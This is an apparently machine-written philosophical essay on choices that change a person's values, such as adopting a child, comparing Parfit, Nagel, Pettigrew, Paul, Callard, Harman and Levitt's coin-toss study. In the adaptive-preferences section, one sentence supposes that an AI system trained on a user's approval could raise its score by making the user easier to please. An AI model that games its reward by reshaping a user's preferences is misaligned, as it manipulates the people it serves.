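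Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. If he is so distinct from the older man that only he can release the wife, he is also too distinct to sign away the older man's land. Parfit himself finds it plausible that people can bind only themselves. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over the roughly twenty years he assumes have passed, so her promise may bind her less. The older man also keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects. She made her promise to her husband, and not only to the socialist in him, so he should keep some right to release her. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether her remaining duty and his remaining right cancel out. He also argues that if the change of self amounts to a death, she is a widow with no standing to revoke anything.

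The objection about the land is the most serious of these. The young Russian disposes of property that he will receive only later, and recruits someone to block his own protests. The objection would be weaker if he already owned the estate and gave it away immediately. His later self would be poorer than he would like, but people's choices constantly leave their later selves with less of something.

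The case for binding a later self also depends on why the change is likely to happen. The young Russian expected comfort to weaken his ideals. If the older man says only that he enjoys being rich, he confirms that fear. But he might say that he has seen neighbouring estates broken up and the peasants ruined by debt. The young man wanted to help the peasants, so he had reason to want his wife to listen to that. A pledge that she could set aside on evidence of harm to them, but not just because her husband asked, would have served his ideals better than the one he got from her.

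### Nagel's argument and the claims of earlier selves

The best-known argument against giving the present this authority comes from Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*. He holds that a person must take her future interests into account because the present is merely one time among others. Suppose a man will be thirsty on tomorrow's walk. On Nagel's view, the reason he will have to drink tomorrow gives him a reason to pack water tonight, even if he doesn't care tonight about tomorrow's thirst. If future reasons did not give rise to present ones in this way, Nagel argues, a man could have good reason to do things he knows he will later have reason to undo, and rationality would permit his "plottings against his future self", of which the young Russian's document is an example.

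Parfit replies that this is not a contradiction, because the reasons belong to one person at different times. He admits that following present values can lead to worse results. Suppose a woman cares about wild birds at thirty and about her town's theatre at sixty. At each age she can do 1 unit of good for the cause she cares about then, or 3 units for the cause she cares about at the other age. If she always follows her present values, each cause gets 1. If she always helps the other cause, each gets 3, which is better by the values she holds at either age. But self-interested people can face the same problem with one another, when each would gain if all of them cooperated and none does. Defenders of the self-interest theory don't usually think this refutes it, so they can't use the woman's loss to refute the present-aim theory.

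*Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues in another reply that I don't already have my later interests just because I'll be the same person when I have them. I can change my mind about matters of central importance and still be the same person.

Nagel's argument is also hard to confine to one life. He meant it as a model for altruism. Just as the present is one time among many, I am one person among many, so other people's interests should give me reasons too. Anyone who uses the argument on behalf of Ana's later self has to explain why it does not also apply to other people. According to Parfit, Nagel later accepted that some reasons hold only for particular people.

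The argument bears less on changes of value than it first appears to. Thirst, pain and poverty will be bad for the man on almost any values he might come to hold, so he should guard against them. But Nagel allowed that the adventurous young man could give his later values no weight if he was convinced they were worthless. He would then be treating his present values as valid at all times, including his middle age, and so would not be favouring the present simply because it is the present.

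Another objection is that every earlier self was equally entitled to go by its own values. If Ana may now disregard what she valued at twenty, then at twenty she was entitled to disregard what she values now. If she had made an irrevocable commitment at that age, she would have been acting reasonably, and she would be living with it today. She was probably just as sure of herself then. The Dutch finding that values change most in early adulthood would have been a reason to doubt that hers would last, but not evidence that they were mistaken.

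Parfit takes this worry seriously and describes being struck by the arrogance of his present certainty. But he thinks that if he is no more likely to be right now than he was at twenty, he is probably no more likely to be right than many other thoughtful people, and he should give weight to their values too. He doesn't claim to have resolved the matter, since it also seems absurd to say that he must not value more what he values more.

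He has a neater answer for someone who expects to grow wiser. If she can predict a particular change of mind and believes the later view will be better justified, she has in effect already changed her mind. This works only if she knows what the later view will be, so it doesn't help someone who expects parenthood to teach her something but can't say what.

### What Ana should do

By her present values, Ana rates staying childless at 7 and adopting at 4, so on this view she should stay childless. The 9 and the 2 she would give as a parent don't count in their own right. A practical advantage of this view is that Ana compares only numbers from one utility function, so she doesn't need to put her present and later values on a common scale.

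How convincing the verdict is depends on why she prefers to be childless. She may be committed to work that she believes matters more than raising a child and that she couldn't combine with it. She would then regard her values as a parent as a mistake, and the argument that convinced the vegetarian would apply to her. But she may just not feel drawn to parenthood, while thinking it as worthwhile as the life she has. In that case she is more like Parfit with his poetry, and she can't dismiss her later values as an error. Because of a 3-point preference that she doesn't think anyone else need share, she would be turning down a life she would come to rate 9, and she would have to turn it down even if she would come to rate it 90. It is more natural for her to weigh her present and later selves together.

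## The view that the values of every period of life count

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* gives the fullest account of how to weigh the values of different periods. He treats a person as something like a committee whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them until she steps down and passes the power to the next self, as Pettigrew puts it in a blog post about the book. Because her decisions affect later selves, she has something like a moral duty to consider their values, though she may give her own a bit more weight. Nagel's view is more demanding, because he thought the present was merely one time among others.

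The selves don't have to pool their beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true, so the other selves have no grounds for complaint if the present self makes the best use of her evidence. They would have grounds if the present self consulted only her own values.

### The weighted sum

Pettigrew scores each act like this:

V(act) = the sum, over all possible states s, of P(s, given the act) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

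A state s specifies what happens and also what the person values at each time from 1 to n. P is how likely she now thinks the state is if she performs the act. U₁(s) is the utility her self at time 1 assigns to what happens in that state, U₂(s) is the utility her self at time 2 assigns to it, and so on. The α's are the weights of the selves. They each lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can differ from one state to another. The formula differs from the standard one only in replacing the single U with a weighted average of several utilities.

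Ana has one present self and one later self in each outcome. If the present self's weight is a, the later self's is 1 − a. Adoption then scores 4a + 9(1 − a), and childlessness scores 7a + 7(1 − a), which is always 7. Adoption scores higher only if a is below 0.4. At 0.5 it scores 6.5, so she should stay childless, and at 0.3 it scores 7.5, so she should adopt. Although she would love being a parent, adoption loses when the two selves count equally because it lowers her present self's score by 3 points and raises her later self's by only 2. The later self gains so little because she would also have been content, at 7, if she had stayed childless.

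These sums hold only if Ana is certain to change. Suppose she thinks that, if she adopted, there is a 40 per cent chance she would still rate parenthood at 4. With a at 0.3, adoption scores 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.1, and she should stay childless after all. Adoption would score higher only if she were more than about 86 per cent sure of the change.

Pettigrew counts only what each self thinks of the outcome she lives in. This excludes the 2 Ana would give childlessness as a parent and the 3 she would later give adoption as a childless woman. In a later paper, Pettigrew applies the account to nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. If a campaign nudged Ana into adopting, she would be very glad of it, but at equal weights adoption would still score below childlessness.

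### Bykvist's account

Bykvist also counts a person's feelings about a life only while she is leading it. If Ana applies this to the years after her decision, she compares the parent's 9 with the childless woman's 7 and adopts a child. Pettigrew's formula gives the same result when a is 0.

The principle also gives an answer in Bykvist's own example, where someone would regret either marrying or staying single. Suppose she would rate marriage at 5 and single life at 8 if she married, but single life at 3 and marriage at 6 if she stayed single. Under the principle, she should compare 5 with 3 and marry, even though she will then wish she hadn't.

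That result is uncomfortable, and Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that the difficulty goes deeper. If a person's preferences determine what is better for her, and her desires determine what is good for her, the two standards may contradict each other. In the marriage example, her desire for married life when she is married is stronger than her desire for single life would be if she were single, so marriage seems better for her. But once she is married, she prefers being single, so by her preferences the single life is better.

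Under Bykvist's principle, Ana doesn't have to choose weights, but her present values no longer count either, except where they affect how she will feel later. This may be acceptable for someone who merely isn't drawn to parenthood. But the vegetarian who expects to be happily eating meat at 50 would have to ignore her conviction that eating meat is wrong.

### Why an average, and why of utilities

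Pettigrew thinks that a committee that votes on its options without asking why its members favour them can preserve an agreement that is only superficial. In one of his examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Each rates staying at home at 0, a film she likes at 3 and a film she dislikes at −5. Maura likes biopics, Noni likes political dramas, and each is 75 per cent sure that the film is the kind she likes. Each therefore gives the cinema an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and both vote to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will rate it 3 and the other −5, for an average of −1, which is worse than staying at home. Pettigrew therefore averages the utilities first and brings in the probabilities afterwards.

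The drawback is that the result can now depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Maura and Noni should go if they list only "seeing *Washington*", which they both rate at 1, but they should stay at home if they list the two kinds of film separately. The same thing can happen to one person whose values shift as she learns more. In Pettigrew's example of deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, adopting scores 2 against 1 for not adopting when the outcomes leave out Sophie's temperament, but 0 against 1 when they specify whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves ever cares about, since further detail would change nobody's utilities. No one deciding about a child could do this, so Ana has to hope that the details she leaves out wouldn't reverse the result.

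Pettigrew also has to explain why he takes a weighted average and not, say, a median or a geometric mean. He argues that a compromise shouldn't lie further from people's views than it has to. Suppose three friends rate the cinema and darts like this:

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |

A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 4 for darts is closer to each of them than a compromise of 6 and 1. If we measure distance as we would on a map, weighted averages are the only compromises with no alternative that is closer to everyone. Pettigrew defends this measure by deriving it from five conditions. One is that the distance between two people doesn't change when they give something new the same rating.

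In Ana's case this argument rules out very little. The formula uses only one rating from each self for each outcome, and every number from 4 to 9 is some weighted average of 4 and 9. For example, their geometric mean is 6, but a weighted average also gives 6 if a is 0.6. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the weights.

### How much each self counts

Pettigrew finds hardly any weights irrational. He doesn't think rationality requires a person to weight all her selves equally, because that could leave her alienated from her own decisions. Equal weighting is also ambiguous in Ana's case. With a weight of 0.5, her present self counts as much as all her later years together. If she counted every year equally and expected fifty years as a parent, the present year would get a weight of 1/51, and adoption would score about 8.9.

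His suggestions about weights start from Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Shared memories, beliefs and experiences are one kind of connection. These usually fade with time, so distant selves would tend to count for less.

Sacrifice can also give a person reason to respect earlier wishes. Pettigrew imagines a young woman named Roshni whose grandmother worked long hours in hard manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school. Later, the grandmother set aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother, who has just died, hoped Roshni would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Similarly, he thinks Blandine, who dropped music for physics, may give some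 weight to what her younger self wanted, because that self gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without that work she wouldn't have her place to study physics.

This would explain why past wishes only sometimes seem to matter. The boy who wanted to ride a roller coaster at fifty gave up nothing for the man he became. But Roshni's grandmother was trying to help Roshni, whereas the young Blandine was working towards her own musical career. It isn't obvious that a person owes gratitude for benefits that nobody meant her to have in that form.

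The duty to later selves is harder to apply to Ana. If she stays childless, the parent who would have rated adoption at 9 never exists, so Ana hasn't neglected anyone. Pettigrew can still count the 9, because it is how good that life would seem to the person living it. But the 9 is then a reason to think the outcome good, rather than something Ana owes to anyone.

### Who sets the weights

The third kind of connection is similarity of values, and it has drawn the most criticism. Pettigrew's example is Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He now wants to give the money away, but expects that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, partly because his values in retirement will differ so much from his present ones that they should count for less.

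Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies with the case of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. Fernanda wants to spend the money on portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits now. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows that weighting, but it also allows nearly any other. Burri concludes that the formula offers limited guidance, although she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

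A post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog raises a related worry about "parochialism". Someone who discounts her later selves in proportion to how much their values differ from hers will never choose a path that she expects to change her greatly. Yet she may consider many ways of valuing things perfectly reasonable, even though they are far from her own.

Both criticisms raise the question of why the present self should set the weights when her authority is what is in dispute. Suppose Ana now thinks her present self should get a weight of 0.7, while as a parent she would think 0.2 was right. If we average the two, we get 0.45, adoption scores 6.75, and she should stay childless. If we count the parent's opinion twice, we get about 0.37, adoption scores about 7.2, and she should adopt. So we would need weights for the opinions about weights, and those would be open to the same dispute.

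Pettigrew says that a person must give some weight to the future selves her decision affects, and perhaps some to past selves who made sacrifices for her, but he leaves the exact weights largely open. This requirement doesn't settle Ana's choice, because the result changes only if her later self gets a weight above 0.6. She can still use the formula to see which weights would support each choice. If she says that every year of her life matters equally to her, for example, she can't easily defend staying childless on these figures.

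### Whether the numbers share a scale

All these sums put Ana's 4 and 9 on the same scale. Pettigrew measures how strongly a single self wants something by the risks she would take to get it. We give Ana's worst outcome 0 and her best 10. If she has no preference between adopting for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, adoption gets 4. We can do the same for Ana as a parent, but we still won't know whether her 9 represents a stronger desire than the childless Ana's 7. If we halve the parent's figures, adoption scores 4a + 4.5(1 − a), which is below 7 whatever the weights.

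In an ordinary committee, the members' ratings only need to use units of the same size. If one member adds 3 to all her ratings, every option's score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But Ana's options bring different selves into existence, so the zero point matters too. If we add 3 to both of the parent's figures, making them 12 and 5, she still prefers adoption by the same margin. At equal weights, though, adoption now scores 8 and beats childlessness.

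Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to match different people's scales, and Pettigrew considers whether they would work for selves. One is to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 1. But then a man would value a lemon ice cream more each time he imagined a more horrible torture, because everything above the worst outcome would move up the scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person imagine herself into each of the others and compare their situations from the inside. Ana may be unable to do this with a self whom parenthood has changed. A third method is to find two things that both selves value equally, such as two flavours of ice cream. This fails because utilities belong to whole outcomes. If Ana eats the ice cream as a parent, the outcome includes her being a parent, which the two selves value differently.

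Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes in value with gaps between values. Suppose Ana now rates adopting at 4 and staying childless and getting a job she has always wanted at 9, a gap of 5. If as a parent she could tell that her rating of parenthood had risen by as much as that gap, it would have gone from 4 to 9. If she could also tell that her rating of childlessness had fallen by the same amount, it would have gone from 7 to 2. Those two judgements would fix the unit and the zero of her later scale.

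People seem able to make rough judgements of this kind, as when a mother says she loves this life more than she ever wanted the old one. But she is judging after the change and from memory, and Jarrett's doubts about how well people remember their former selves apply here too. Ana has to decide beforehand, perhaps by asking other parents. She would need an accurate answer, because at equal weights adoption comes out ahead if the later figure is above 10.

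### A later self who is easy to please

Suppose that parenthood would lead Ana to rate adoption at 20. If a is the weight given to her present self, adoption now scores 4a + 20(1 − a), and it wins whenever a is below about 0.81. At equal weights it scores 12. Even if her present self gets four fifths of the weight, it scores 7.2, and she should adopt. Only how strongly she would come to want it has changed, while the child and the life they would have together are the same.

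A problem with counting the values of every period is that a person can raise her score by changing what she wants, which can be easier than improving her life. In Pettigrew's example, an activist can either reduce the oppression in her society or learn to value the society as it is. Suppose she has three selves with equal weights, all of whom would rate the society at 4 if she reformed it. If she gives up, the first two rate it at 2, but the last has adapted to it and rates it at 9. Giving up then scores an average of 4.33, while reform scores 4. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by adjusting to what is available. An AI system trained to maximise its user's total approval over time could likewise raise its score by making the user easier to please.

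Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable and in some cases monstrous. Giving no weight to selves with impermissible values would exclude an activist who has come to value oppression, but not someone who is accused of having sold out for swapping demanding but harmless ambitions for easier ones. For these cases, he gives later selves less weight the further their values are from the present ones. A more extreme later self therefore gets less weight, which he thinks offsets her extremity in Fernando's case.

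Whether they balance depends on how fast the weight falls. Suppose Ana's present figure is 4, and she gives her later self a weight of 0.5 when the later figure is 9, a difference of 5. If the later figure is 20 instead, the difference is 16. If the weight is inversely proportional to the difference, it falls to about 0.16, and adoption scores 6.5, the same as before. If the weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the difference, it falls only to about 0.28, and adoption wins with about 8.5.

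Even if the weight falls fast enough, Pettigrew's reply gives equal weight to later selves who seem to deserve very different treatment. Ana might come to rate adoption at 20 because her standards had dropped, or because she had learned something about raising a child that she could not have known beforehand. Either way, her later values would be equally far from her present ones.

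## The view that later values can be better informed

If raising a child would teach Ana something that led her to value parenthood highly, her later values seem to deserve more trust than her present ones. Some goods are hard to appreciate without experience. Someone who has never learned to follow a string quartet may believe that a piece is a masterpiece and still be bored by it. After some years of listening she loves it, and this seems to be more than a change of taste, because she now hears things in the music that she used to miss. People may come to appreciate a craft, a long marriage or a child in the same way.

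A parent also seems better placed to compare life with and without children, having lived both, but that isn't enough to make her an authority. The experience has to improve her judgement as well as change it. A heroin addict has lived both with and without the drug, and hardly anyone would defer to his view of it. The parent's knowledge of childless life is also incomplete. If Ana adopts at 35, she will never find out what it is like to be childless at 60, so each of her possible later selves will know something the other doesn't.

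### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing such choices can't make them rationally in the usual way. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what being a vampire would be like, and becoming one would also change what a person cared about. Someone whose vampire friends were all delighted still couldn't tell whether they had discovered something wonderful or had only come to want what vampires want.

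According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in both these ways. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like, but probably leaves her aims in life alone. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of an experience that does both. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To use the standard rules of choice, a person needs a value for each possible outcome.
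2. The value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it is like for her.
3. She can't know what it is like until she has done it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can study everything science has discovered about colour and still not know what it is like to see red.
4. So she can't give becoming a parent a value beforehand.
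5. Even if she could, the experience might change her preferences unpredictably, and the value might no longer be right.

If Paul is right, the ratings in Ana's table are unreliable, however its rows are weighed. She can't know that she would rate adoption at 9 as a parent, and even her present rating of 4 is a guess about a life she can't imagine.

Many philosophers reject the third step. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine beforehand. Someone who has helped to bring up a much younger brother, for example, has some idea of what it involves. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience, so parenthood wouldn't be transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition but leaves open how many prospective parents the argument applies to. Others think the obstacle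 is only a weak imagination. Nomy Arpaly points out that most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though they could have worked it out. Paul's claim is strongest for changes such as gaining sight or hearing, where a person may have had no similar experience.

Paul proposes that people considering a transformative experience ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. They can rationally choose or refuse the experience, depending on whether they value that discovery for its own sake.

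This is a strange reason to adopt a child, since it leaves out concern for the child. It is also of little use to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as adopting a child and entering a convent, because she would discover something either way. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that the wish for new preferences is as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child, so it can't explain why a person chose one over the other.

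### What other people can tell her

Ana could also ask parents. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what is inside. It seems rational to look. Similarly, Ana might not need to know what parenthood is like if she can find out how parents like her rate it. If four out of five rate it at 9 and the rest at 3, she could expect to rate it at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, which is more than the 7 she expects from staying childless.

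Paul answers that most people decide whether to have children by considering what the life would be like, and someone who relies on such reports isn't choosing on that basis. She also thinks that a choice this personal should rest on values the person has assigned herself, or it won't be authentic. That differs from the original complaint. It may be a pity if Ana has to decide by looking at other people's ratings, but that doesn't make her decision irrational, because she would be using them to predict her own.

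Finding people like her is harder. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't conclude that her own chance is 50 per cent. Similarly, many parents wanted children from the start, while Ana would rather not have any, so their ratings may be weak evidence of what hers would be.

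### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised much of this problem in 2006, in an essay on what she called big decisions, such as marrying, emigrating or having a child. These decisions change a person's core beliefs and desires, and they are hard or impossible to undo. The person choosing can therefore decide by the reasons she has now or by those she will have later, and Ullmann-Margalit thought either basis arbitrary. She didn't call such decisions irrational, because that would imply there was a rational way to make them.

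She did think people could make them reasonably, by making the change more gradual and keeping it reversible for as long as possible. A couple can live together before they marry, and Ana could look after a friend's child for a few weeks. This is sensible advice, and it would give Ana some of the experience that Paul says she lacks. But small steps can change a person too, so by the time Ana has to decide, she may no longer be judging the trial by the values she began with.

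### Callard's aspiration

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, argues that people can rationally work their way towards a new value. She calls this aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve something she already values. In an example of self-cultivation, Callard gave up vegetarianism and even tried to learn to enjoy meat, because her relatives in Hungary kept cooking it for her and she wanted to be a good guest. Her attitude to meat changed only because she already valued hospitality.

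Her attempt to become a classicist was different. When she started graduate school, she saw something good in a classicist's life but couldn't have said what it was. She worked through thousands of pages of translation, wrote Greek prose and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and only gradually began to see why any of it was worth doing.

Callard's other example is Bill, who has never cared for classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or impress anyone. If he says he is doing it for the value of music, his words sound hollow, because he can't yet appreciate that value. He may believe that music is valuable, but on Callard's account valuing it also involves responding to it emotionally, seeing it as giving him reasons to act and thinking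 that these responses are justified.

It seems that if Bill already values the music, he isn't acquiring a new value, and if he doesn't, he has no reason to take the class. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that he has a proleptic reason, which is one that a person acts on while knowing that her grasp of the value behind it is defective and needs to improve. For example, Bill might go to a concert because a friend he admires loves Brahms. He knows that this isn't what makes Brahms worth hearing, but it gives him a reason to go until he can hear for himself what does. The reason doesn't follow from his old values, but he isn't acting blindly, because he can already tell that he is missing something.

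Callard admits that a stubborn opponent could redescribe every such case. The opponent would say that Bill must have had some slight liking for music, which explains his efforts just as hospitality explains her eating meat. Callard thinks this is harder to say about university students, who have come partly to find out what is worth wanting. Small children, by contrast, have parents and teachers who decide what is good for them, and shoppers know what they want before they pay for it. An opponent might still answer that the students are curious and that this is an ordinary desire. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* makes the opposite complaint, that Callard's aspirants seem to have intellectual respect for their pursuits but no desire to engage in them. Most people who take up music probably enjoy some of it already. That would make Callard's special kind of reason less necessary,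 but it would also make it easier to see how someone can rationally come to value something new.

Callard thinks parenthood can fit this pattern, because prospective parents often spend a long time thinking and learning about it before they commit. Paul argues that the grief of people who want a child and can't have one is irrational, on much the same grounds as her argument about choosing. Callard's account would help to explain that grief, since someone who has spent years preparing to be a parent may already have part of the value whose loss she is mourning.

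But aspiring to a value doesn't show that it is good. Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. A recruit to a cult may also rely on mentors, have a dim sense of something important and feel that it is becoming clearer. The account also gives Ana no reason to adopt unless, despite preferring childlessness, she has begun to suspect that there is something in parenthood she can't yet see.

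### Why being glad afterwards proves little

Ana might decide that she doesn't need to understand parenthood now if she knows she will be glad of it later. People often reason this way. Elizabeth Harman, choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film, realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day. That seems a good reason to have worked, but Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes other cases where the same reasoning goes wrong.

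A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and be glad that it existed. She should still wait, because her life would go much better if she became a mother when she was older. If she went ahead, there would be nothing wrong with her being glad. She would love that particular child, and she could reasonably refuse to wish it away while admitting that waiting would have been wiser.

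Harman uses the name Reflection for Desires for a tempting principle: if I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and I won't be any worse informed or a worse judge by then, I should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a well-informed future self is like an expert on it. But the preferences that are reasonable for a person also depend on whom she loves, and that changes. The girl doesn't yet love the child she might have, so she doesn't yet have her later self's reason for wanting him to exist.

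Harman also applies this to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and are later glad of the person their child has become. She thinks that they should have chosen the implant but that their gladness is still reasonable. Unlike the case of the girl, this example depends on her claim that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, which she admits is controversial.

Harman concludes that expecting to be glad about a choice is usually some evidence that it is right, but that several things can cancel this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone happy with terrible decisions. It may rest on misleading evidence, as when an explorer wrongly believes she has made a great discovery. It may come from love for someone who exists only because of the choice. Or the person may be glad because she can no longer identify with who she would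 otherwise have been.

The last two apply to Ana. If she adopts, the 9 she gives parenthood may come largely from her love for a particular child. If she stays childless, she may be glad partly because the mother she would have become seems like a stranger to her. Her gladness would be reasonable in either case, but it wouldn't show that she had chosen well.

She can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her more glad. As a parent she would prefer her own life by 9 to 2, and as a childless woman by only 7 to 3. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make all of them considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, but if she didn't, she would feel only mildly satisfied at having been sensible. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, so a strong preference afterwards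 is not a sign of a better choice.

Parents may still have learned something, but Ana has to separate what a parent has learned from what that parent feels about their own child. Harman's 2015 paper considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they don't make this separation themselves. Ana can help them make it by asking whether someone like her should become a parent. A father who says he would never undo his daughter's adoption has told Ana little. But if he says that someone with her doubts and her kind of work should think twice, or that she would find in parenthood what he found, he is using his experience to judge a choice that doesn't involve his daughter.

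### The coin-toss experiment

Comparing people who made a big change with people who didn't is also misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. To avoid this problem, the economist Steven Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on a website. Because the coin was random, those who got heads, which usually meant making the change, should have been much like those who got tails. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses over about a year from January 2013. Among the important questions, the most common were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) and whether to end a relationship (1,686). Levitt surveyed people again after two months and six months.

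In the earlier working paper of the same name, Levitt (2016) reports that on the important questions about 56 per cent of respondents acted in line with the coin, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Heads therefore made a change about 12 percentage points more likely. To estimate how the changes affected happiness, he divided the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who made a change. For example, if the heads group had been 0.24 points happier on the ten-point scale, each extra change would have raised happiness by an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.12 = 2 points.

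After two months there was no clear effect. After six months, an important change was estimated in the working paper to raise happiness by about one standard deviation, which is very large. In the published article, people whose coin toss came up in favour of change were also more satisfied with their decisions and more likely to say they would decide the same way again. If undecided people were judging their options well, neither choice should have left them happier on average than the other. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about big changes.

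Levitt's participants were not typical. They were mostly young, male, highly educated and familiar with his *Freakonomics* work, and they were willing to let a coin influence a major decision. Only 8,159 completed the six-month survey. Judging by what friends and relatives reported at two months, about 86 per cent of those who had obeyed the coin replied, against 80 per cent of those who hadn't. Levitt thinks this difference exaggerates how many people followed the coin, but he sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness.

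The experiment provides little evidence about Ana's decision. Only 42 tosses were about adopting, and 415 were about having a child. If 21 of those 42 came up heads and the coin had its average effect, it would have caused two or three extra adoptions. The last survey was also only six months after the toss, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

It is even weaker evidence about whose values are better. Someone who is happier after leaving a miserable job may have the same values she had when she was hesitating, and may only have misjudged what life without the job would be like. Even if her values did change, being happier wouldn't show that the new ones were wiser.

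### What parents' regret can show

Surveys that ask parents whether they regret having children come closer to Ana's question, but the answers are hard to interpret. By Harman's argument, a parent who reports no regret may only be expressing love for the child she has, so a low rate of regret would be weak evidence that most parents had chosen well. A parent who reports regret does so despite that love, so her answer is harder to dismiss. Still, Harman leaves open whether some experiences could lead people to reasonably regret even a choice that was right.

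"Regret" can also mean different things. Harman distinguishes wishing, all things considered, that one had acted otherwise from recognising that the choice involved a loss. A mother who says she regrets having children might mean only that she misses her old career. Another might wish she had chosen differently because her partner left and the money ran out, yet think as highly of parenthood as she ever did. Someone who regrets not having had children is, like Ana, comparing her life with one she has had to imagine.

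## The view that a person has true values beneath the changes

A mother who regrets having children may say that she was never really the maternal type. Another mother may say that having children brought out who she really was. Both assume that some values are truly a person's own, whatever she wants at the moment. If Ana has such values, she can ask which choice fits them, without having to weigh her present self against a later one.

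Philosophers have given two main accounts of what makes a value truly someone's own. On the endorsement account, a person's own values are the ones she endorses when she reflects on what she wants. On the adviser account, they are what an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of her who reasons well, would want for her.

### Values a person endorses

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, which are second-order desires that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the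 drug, so as to understand his patients, and still make sure that he can't take any. His desire to feel the craving is a second-order desire but not a volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never cared which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore his craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted, but the craving is his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not.

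Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are only more desires. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the second of these desires to win. Watson sees no reason why the last desire should count as what the man really wants when the craving doesn't. The man might not care about that desire either. Frankfurt had foreseen that one could ask the same question about third-order desires, and so on without end. He answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves nothing further to ask. Watson replies that refusing to go further is arbitrary.

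Watson instead separates what a person values from what she merely desires. Her values are the aims and principles she would put forward, when calm and honest with herself, as those of a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson doesn't count everything a person has absorbed from her upbringing as a value either. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married.

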